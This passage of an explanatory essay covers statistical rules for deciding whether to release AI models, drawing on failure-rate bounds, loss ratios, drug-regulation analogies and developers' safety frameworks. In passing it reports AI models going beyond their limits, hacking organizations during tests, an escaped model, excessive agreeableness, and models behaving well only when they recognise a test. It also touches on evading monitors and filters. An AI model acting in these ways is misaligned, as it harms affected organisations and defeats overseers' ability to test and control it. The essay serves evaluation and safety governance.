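Anthropic then turned the Mythos 5 case into a test. In a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside its stated limits, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had never run a test like this before the incidents. The narrative of the case gave little indication of how common the behavior was, but Anthropic would not have known to measure it otherwise.

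### Disclosure, attackers and developers who look harder

Some details would help attackers. If a report printed the exact prompts that made a model explain how to produce a poison, readers could reuse them. But the number and severity of failures, along with a general description, rarely help an attacker much. When Anthropic described all three incidents in July, it did not name the organizations and, to protect them, withheld most of the transcripts.

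Outside evaluators can check what the public can't see. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that it was giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. It said that not everything could be published because some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Readers have less reason to accept commercial sensitivity as a justification, so a report that omits information should state which reason applies.

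A review can disclose a disagreement with a developer without revealing the private evidence. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

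The incentive to avoid looking for failures is harder to deal with. The day after Anthropic published the results of its search, PBS ran the headline *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). A developer that had never searched its transcripts would have had nothing to report and would have avoided this coverage.

Publishing the number of runs removes part of this penalty. Suppose two developers' models each fail severely once in 10,000 runs. The first developer runs its model 100,000 times and finds ten failures. The second stops after 1,000 runs and finds none, which happens 90% of the time. The first developer looks worse by raw counts, but its upper confidence bound is about 170 failures per million runs, compared with about 3,000 for the second.

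This works only when testers draw runs in the same way. A team that hunts for failures, by attacking the model or searching transcripts for the worst cases, will find more of them the harder it tries, and no simple bound accounts for that effort. Its report should therefore state the effort, because ten failures found in a year of expert attacks are a very different result from ten found in an afternoon. OpenAI recommends stating the number of attempts, the time and the cost. It cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which raising the budget tenfold improved a model's performance by up to 59%, with no sign of leveling off.

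If a developer did not search for incidents, readers would also have to treat the number of incidents as unknown. A line such as "Transcripts searched for unauthorized access: 0" would make this clear, and a buyer or regulator could ask every developer to report that number. Anthropic has said that it will regularly publish what it learns about its models' behavior, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. If other companies did the same, readers could compare a developer that found nothing with one that found three incidents, although only people with access to the transcripts could check whether either developer had followed its own criteria.

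## Rules for deciding whether to release a model

A developer with a complete evaluation report still has to decide whether to release the model. A decision rule, which the developer sets before testing, specifies which results permit, restrict or stop a release. Without one, a developer with a launch date to meet can usually find a reason to dismiss the latest failure.

### Two rules for the same limit

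Suppose a developer wants to avoid releasing any model that fails severely once in 1,000 runs or more often. It could use either of these rules:

- release the model if it has no severe failures in 2,995 runs
- release the model if it has at most one severe failure in 4,742 runs

A model that fails exactly once in 1,000 runs has a 5% chance of passing under either rule. Under the zero-failure rule, that chance is $0.999^{2995} \approx 0.05$. Under the one-failure rule, it is the chance of no failures plus the chance of exactly one:

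$$0.999^{4742} + 4742\,(0.001)(0.999)^{4741} \approx 0.009 + 0.041 = 0.05.$$

The rules differ in how often they reject models that are safer than the limit. A model that fails once in 10,000 runs is ten times safer than the limit, but the zero-failure rule rejects it 26% of the time, compared with 8% for the one-failure rule. The table shows the chance of passing under both rules and under a third that allows two failures.

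| True failure rate | No failures in 2,995 runs | At most 1 in 4,742 | At most 2 in 6,300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% | 31% | 39% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 55% | 75% | 87% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 92% | 97% |

Factories use the same kind of rule to accept or reject shipments of parts. They call the chance of accepting a bad shipment the consumer's risk and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. With a fixed number of runs, lowering one risk raises the other. If a developer did 2,995 runs and allowed one failure, it would have a 4% chance of rejecting a model that fails once in 10,000 runs and a 20% chance of passing a model that fails once in 1,000.

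More runs can lower both risks. With 10,000 runs and up to four failures allowed, the less safe model passes 3% of the time and the safer one fails 0.4% of the time. Model B, the invented model with five severe failures in 10,000 runs, would miss this standard by one failure.

Developers have to choose a release rule before they see the results. Suppose a developer plans to release a model if it has no failures in 2,995 runs, sees one failure, and then extends the test to 4,742 runs because a rule allowing one failure could still permit release. A model that fails on average once in 1,000 runs can now pass with no failures in the first 2,995 runs or with one in 4,742, so its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. The stopping boundaries in the RotaTeq trial dealt with a similar problem.

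### Deriving the threshold from the costs

The 5% in these rules is only a convention. Kaur instead derives the required strength of evidence from the cost of each mistake. Let $C_R$ be the cost of releasing an unsafe model and $C_D$ the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. If $P$ is the probability after the test that the model is unsafe, releasing it has the lower expected cost when

$$P\,C_R \le (1-P)\,C_D, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \frac{P}{1-P} \le \frac{C_D}{C_R} = \frac{1}{L}.$$

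Here $L$ is the loss ratio, the number of times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay an acceptable one. The left side of the second inequality is the odds that the model is unsafe. These equal the prior odds $O_0$, from before the test, multiplied by the likelihood ratio $\Lambda$ of the result. The developer should therefore release the model when

$$\Lambda \le \tau = \frac{1}{L\,O_0}.$$

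Kaur gives the example of a regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay and starts from even odds that the model is unsafe. The threshold $\tau$ is then 0.01. If the acceptable model fails half as often as the unsafe one, the regulator needs 915 runs without a failure to justify release when the unsafe model fails once in 100 runs, 9,204 when it fails once in 1,000, and 92,097 when it fails once in 10,000.

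The number of clean runs needed can depend heavily on the prior odds. With the same loss ratio and an unsafe failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a developer who thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is unsafe needs about 4,800 clean runs. One who puts the chance at 1% needs about 20, and one who puts it any lower needs no test. Developers tend to be confident in their own models, so someone else should probably set the prior, perhaps based on how many earlier models turned out to be unsafe.

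The formula also works for tests with failures. If the unsafe rate is 1 in 1,000, the acceptable rate is 1 in 2,000, and the runs are independent, Model A's clean result in 10,000 runs has a likelihood ratio of 0.0067. With even prior odds, its developer could release it if the loss from an unsafe release were at most 149 times the loss from a delay. Model B's five failures have a likelihood ratio of 0.215. They still favor the acceptable hypothesis, because five failures in 10,000 runs is the acceptable rate, but B's developer should release it only if the loss from an unsafe release is at most 4.6 times the loss from a delay.

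### Four criteria applied to models A and B

Kaur's formula treats every unsafe model as equally bad. A developer may also want to account for how much harm different failures do, and can do so in several ways.

Expected harm adds up all the failures, with a weight for severity. A cap requires the upper confidence bound on the severe failure rate to be below a limit. A ban stops the release if a listed failure happens even once. Conditional value at risk is the average loss in the worst cases. If $\ell_1 \ge \ell_2 \ge \dots$ are the losses in $n$ runs, from worst to mildest, then for the worst share $\alpha$ it is

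$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{\alpha n} \ell_i.$$

Bank regulators use this measure for trading losses, under the name expected shortfall.

In 10,000 runs, A had 200 mild failures and no severe ones, while B had 95 mild and five severe. In the table, a mild failure counts as one unit of harm.

| Criterion | Model A | Model B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm, severe failure = 10 units | 200 | 145 | B is better |
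| Expected harm, severe failure = 1,000 units | 200 | 5,095 | A is better |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of runs, severe = 10 | 1.0 | 1.45 | A is better |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of runs, severe = 1,000 | 1.0 | 51 | A is better |
| Cap of 1,000 severe failures per million | Bound of 300 | Bound of 1,051 | Only A passes |
| Cap of 200 severe failures per million | Bound of 300 | Bound of 1,051 | Neither passes |
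| Ban on severe failures | 0 | 5 | Only A passes |

Only expected harm can favor B, because it lets 105 fewer mild failures make up for five severe ones. If a severe failure weighs as much as 10 mild ones, expected harm favors B, but the average loss in the worst 1% of runs favors A. Those 100 runs include all of B's failures but only half of A's 200 mild ones. The worst 2% includes all of both models' failures, so B is worse only if a severe failure weighs more than 21 mild ones, as with expected harm. The choice of how much of the tail to include can therefore matter as much as the choice of weight.

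Conditional value at risk is also hard to estimate from a small test. With a weight of 1,000, A's average loss in the worst 1% of runs is 1.0. If A's true severe failure rate were at its upper bound of 300 per million, the expected average would be about 31.

A cap needs no weights and makes the uncertainty explicit. The cap of 200 per million rejects A because 10,000 clean runs are too few to show that A meets it, though about 15,000 would be enough. But a cap ignores mild failures and treats all severe ones alike.

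The strictness of a ban on severe failures depends on the number of runs, so a ban isn't always stricter than a cap. If B's true severe failure rate is 5 in 10,000, it has a 61% chance of having no severe failures in 1,000 runs. Bans are more useful for listed behaviors, such as switching off a monitor, where even one case shows that something needs fixing. After such a case, the developer would have to find the cause and retest the model on new inputs.

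A developer can combine the criteria by banning a few behaviors, capping the rate of other severe failures, and using expected harm to choose among the models that pass.

### Why natalizumab came back

Drug regulators sometimes choose an option between approving a drug and banning it. Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, treats multiple sclerosis, in which the immune system damages the brain and spinal cord. In its main trial, the drug prevented about 500 relapses per 1,000 patients treated for a year, and US regulators approved it in November 2004.

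In February 2005, the drug's makers suspended sales after two patients in another trial developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a viral brain infection that often kills or disables. One of the two had died. Researchers soon found a third case in a patient with Crohn's disease, whose doctors had misdiagnosed it as a brain tumor.

Tarek Yousry and colleagues then reviewed 3,116 people who had taken natalizumab in trials and confirmed no further cases. The three known cases gave an estimated risk of about 1 in 1,000 over an average of 18 months of treatment, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 2.8 in 1,000.

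A ban on fatal brain infections would have ended the drug. Expected harm favored bringing it back for many patients, because relapses are common and can leave people disabled. In March 2006, patients asked an advisory committee to make natalizumab available again, and the committee voted unanimously to recommend it. US regulators allowed sales to resume that June, with several restrictions:

- Doctors, pharmacies, infusion centers and patients all had to enroll in a special program.
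- Patients generally had to take natalizumab without other drugs that suppress or alter the immune system, because both patients with multiple sclerosis who developed PML had also been taking interferon beta.
- Staff had to check for new symptoms before each infusion.
- Doctors had to report on their patients' health at regular intervals.

The restrictions didn't eliminate the risk, and PML later occurred in patients who took only natalizumab. By the end of February 2012, 212 of about 99,600 patients had confirmed cases, or 2.1 in 1,000. That was about double the early estimate, though within its interval.

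But following so many patients let researchers learn who was at risk. PML affected about 11 in 1,000 patients who had antibodies to the virus, had previously taken drugs that suppress the immune system, and had used natalizumab for more than two years. Among patients without antibodies, the risk was below 1 in 10,000. Doctors could then use a blood test to help decide who should take the drug, which was better for patients than a permanent ban or an unrestricted return would have been.

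### Graded responses for AI models

A developer could write similar intermediate steps into a decision rule. With 10,000 runs, for example, it might allow general release after no severe failures, limited access after one to four, and no release after five or more. Models with different true failure rates would have these chances of each outcome:

| True failure rate | General release | Limited access | No release |
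|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Under 0.1% | 3% | 97% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.7% | 43% | 56% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 63% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 10% | Under 0.1% |

Under this rule, a model that fails once in 1,000 runs is almost never released to everyone, and a much safer model is rarely blocked completely. Model A would get a general release, and Model B would not.

Limited access helps most when the developer chooses the users carefully. Giving a random 1% of users access reduces the benefits as much as the harms, so the loss ratio stays the same. Natalizumab went to patients who had a lot to gain and whose doctors watched for symptoms. A similar rule for a model that sometimes gives dangerous medical advice would restrict it to hospitals where doctors check every recommendation.

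A staged release goes to a small group first and expands if few failures appear. Suppose a model would have a million uses a day, and the developer starts with 1% of them. A severe failure that happens once in 10,000 uses would occur about ten times in ten days, instead of 1,000 times in a full release. Even if monitoring caught only 30% of those failures, the developer would have a 95% chance of detecting at least one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safeguards for three stages: containing models during research, testing and closely monitoring them during internal use, and protecting against misuse and misbehavior at scale after release.

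Developers can also add safeguards, as OpenAI did after its models attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a new monitoring system checks every token and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity. The system adds about 20% to computing costs. OpenAI made it mandatory for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its most capable models. The company also paused about two weeks of that training and put its largest frontier training run on hold. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

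Finally, a developer can withdraw a model, as OpenAI did when it reversed the overly agreeable ChatGPT update in 2025. But a developer can't take back copies of an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so its tests before release need to meet a higher standard.

### How developers decide now

Most developers' published rules start from what a model can do rather than how often it fails. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers 12 developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Most of their policies describe levels of dangerous capability and require stronger safeguards for a model that reaches one in testing. One confirmed success may be enough to show that a model has a capability, so the failure rate matters mainly at the next step, when the developer decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

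At that step, OpenAI's standard is to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that version, argues that the framework is a weak commitment because its sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance.

In September 2026, OpenAI decided that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Astra was the first model to reach it and needed stronger safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement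 learning run. OpenAI describes it as an aspiration that this documentation be a safety case, which is a full argument about risk backed by evidence.

Google DeepMind already uses safety cases for release decisions. Under the approach it announced in February 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025), a safety case must show that severe risks have been "minimised to an acceptable level". General release goes ahead only if a company governance body reviews and approves the case. The company updated its framework in April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes the new version as an improvement that still relies on internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

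Anthropic's approach is the most detailed. The misalignment section of its August 2026 *Risk Report* has eight main claims. It rates the expected harm from known misalignment as "low" and the existence of unknown, severe misalignment across many situations as "very unlikely". If such misalignment did exist, catastrophic harm from it would be "somewhat likely to be mitigated", according to the report.

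As thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains, the argument defines risk as total expected catastrophic harm after mitigation. It divides this by type of misalignment and then breaks each part down into

$$\text{probability} \times \text{harm if it occurs} \times \text{share not mitigated}.$$

This is an expected harm calculation with words in place of numbers, and the result depends heavily on how the words are interpreted. If "very unlikely" means 1% and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" means 70%, there is a 0.3% chance of unmitigated harm. If they mean 5% and 55%, the chance is 2.25%, more than seven times as high.

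Anthropic had rated the overall risk "very low" in February. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised the rating to "low" because of the recent cybersecurity incidents. According to thezvi, the claims themselves would have supported "very low", but Anthropic chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. Anthropic also argues in its Risk Report that internal monitoring would probably catch dangerous behavior, but thezvi points out that Anthropic found the unauthorized access in its own tests only after OpenAI's incident led it to look.

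*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, is based solely on the internal version of the Risk Report, and the reviewers call it relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR kept all its conclusions. Reviewers who have only a report can judge whether its argument is sound, but they can't count the failures themselves or check whether the monitoring works. For its later review of the section on automated research, METR also had extensive non-public data.

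None of the three developers' standards for accepting risk sets a numerical limit on how often a severe failure may occur. The numbers in their rules concern other things. For example, one of Anthropic's thresholds is reached when AI progress is twice as fast as it was before AI sped it up.

Developers also sometimes change their thresholds as models approach them. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its framework because it no longer fit the systems being built, though it judged Astra by its existing threshold. Most of the framework dates from 2023, according to Constantin. Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated research and biological weapons. In thezvi's view, developers should usually honor a threshold even when crossing it seems harmless, because people under pressure to release a model will find reasons to make an exception. A developer with a good reason to relax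 a threshold could reduce this problem by applying the new threshold only to later models.

### Objections to numerical limits

Strict limits could make models refuse too many harmless requests. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of severe failures and 1% of harmless requests. If a model fails severely once in 10,000 uses, the filter blocks about 110 harmless requests for each severe failure it prevents. If the model fails once in 100,000 uses, the filter blocks about 1,100. Safeguards against very rare failures can therefore do more harm than good, much as keeping natalizumab off the market would have harmed many patients to protect a few.

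This is a good reason to limit needless refusals as well. A decision rule could, for example, require a model to answer 98% of a set of harmless requests. A model can also avoid some severe failures without refusing. An agent that asks for confirmation before deleting a folder can still do the task.

Another objection, that limits reward weak testing, applies to a rule of "no severe failures", because a short test is likely to find none, but not to a rule based on the upper confidence bound.

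An unsafe model can still meet the bound if the prompts are easy or the grading is poor. If a grader catches only half of the failures, a model that fails once in 1,000 runs passes the 2,995-run test 22% of the time instead of 5%. The rule should therefore require a minimum detection rate on planted failures and a test against a known unsafe model. Kaur also recommends that developers publish their decision criteria and target failure rates before testing, that independent bodies keep some test prompts secret, and that outsiders assess whether the test is good enough for the claim.

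Models that recognize tests are harder to deal with. Kaur notes that if a model adopts a single strategy once it realizes it is being tested, this limits how much can be learned from all the results together. For example, an unsafe model with a 20% chance of recognizing the test and behaving well throughout will pass at least 20% of the time, however many runs there are. A clean result can therefore multiply the odds that the model is safe by at most five.

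The last objection is that numerical limits give false precision, because nobody knows the prior odds or the loss an unsafe release would cause. Kaur acknowledges that published failure rates for leading models are sparse and calls the assumed rates "defensible rather than authoritative". But large errors in the estimated loss may matter less than they seem to. In Kaur's example with an unsafe failure rate of 1 in 1,000, raising the loss ratio from 100 to 1,000 increases the number of clean runs needed from 9,204 to about 13,800. Making the unsafe failure rate ten times lower instead increases the number to 92,097. Developers should therefore take the most care when choosing which failure rate to treat as unacceptable.

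A precise failure rate can still be misleading if it counts runs in which the failure could not have happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports incidents in seven runs out of about 481 million transcripts searched. That rate, about 1 in 69 million, would meet almost any cap, but in most of the transcripts searched, the model could not have broken into a real system.

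Some failures in other fields are also too rare to count directly. Aviation regulators generally require that a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems be expected less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can't test for that long, so they calculate the rate from the failure rates of individual parts and their backups. OpenAI doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous, because new and complex behavior emerges as models become more capable.

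A developer could similarly multiply a model's failure rate by the share of failures that its filter misses. If the model fails once in 10,000 uses and the filter misses one failure in 100, the model and filter together would fail once in a million uses. That holds only if the filter catches the same share of the model's failures in real use as it did in the test. Attackers look for prompts that get past both the model and the filter, so the true rate could be much higher.
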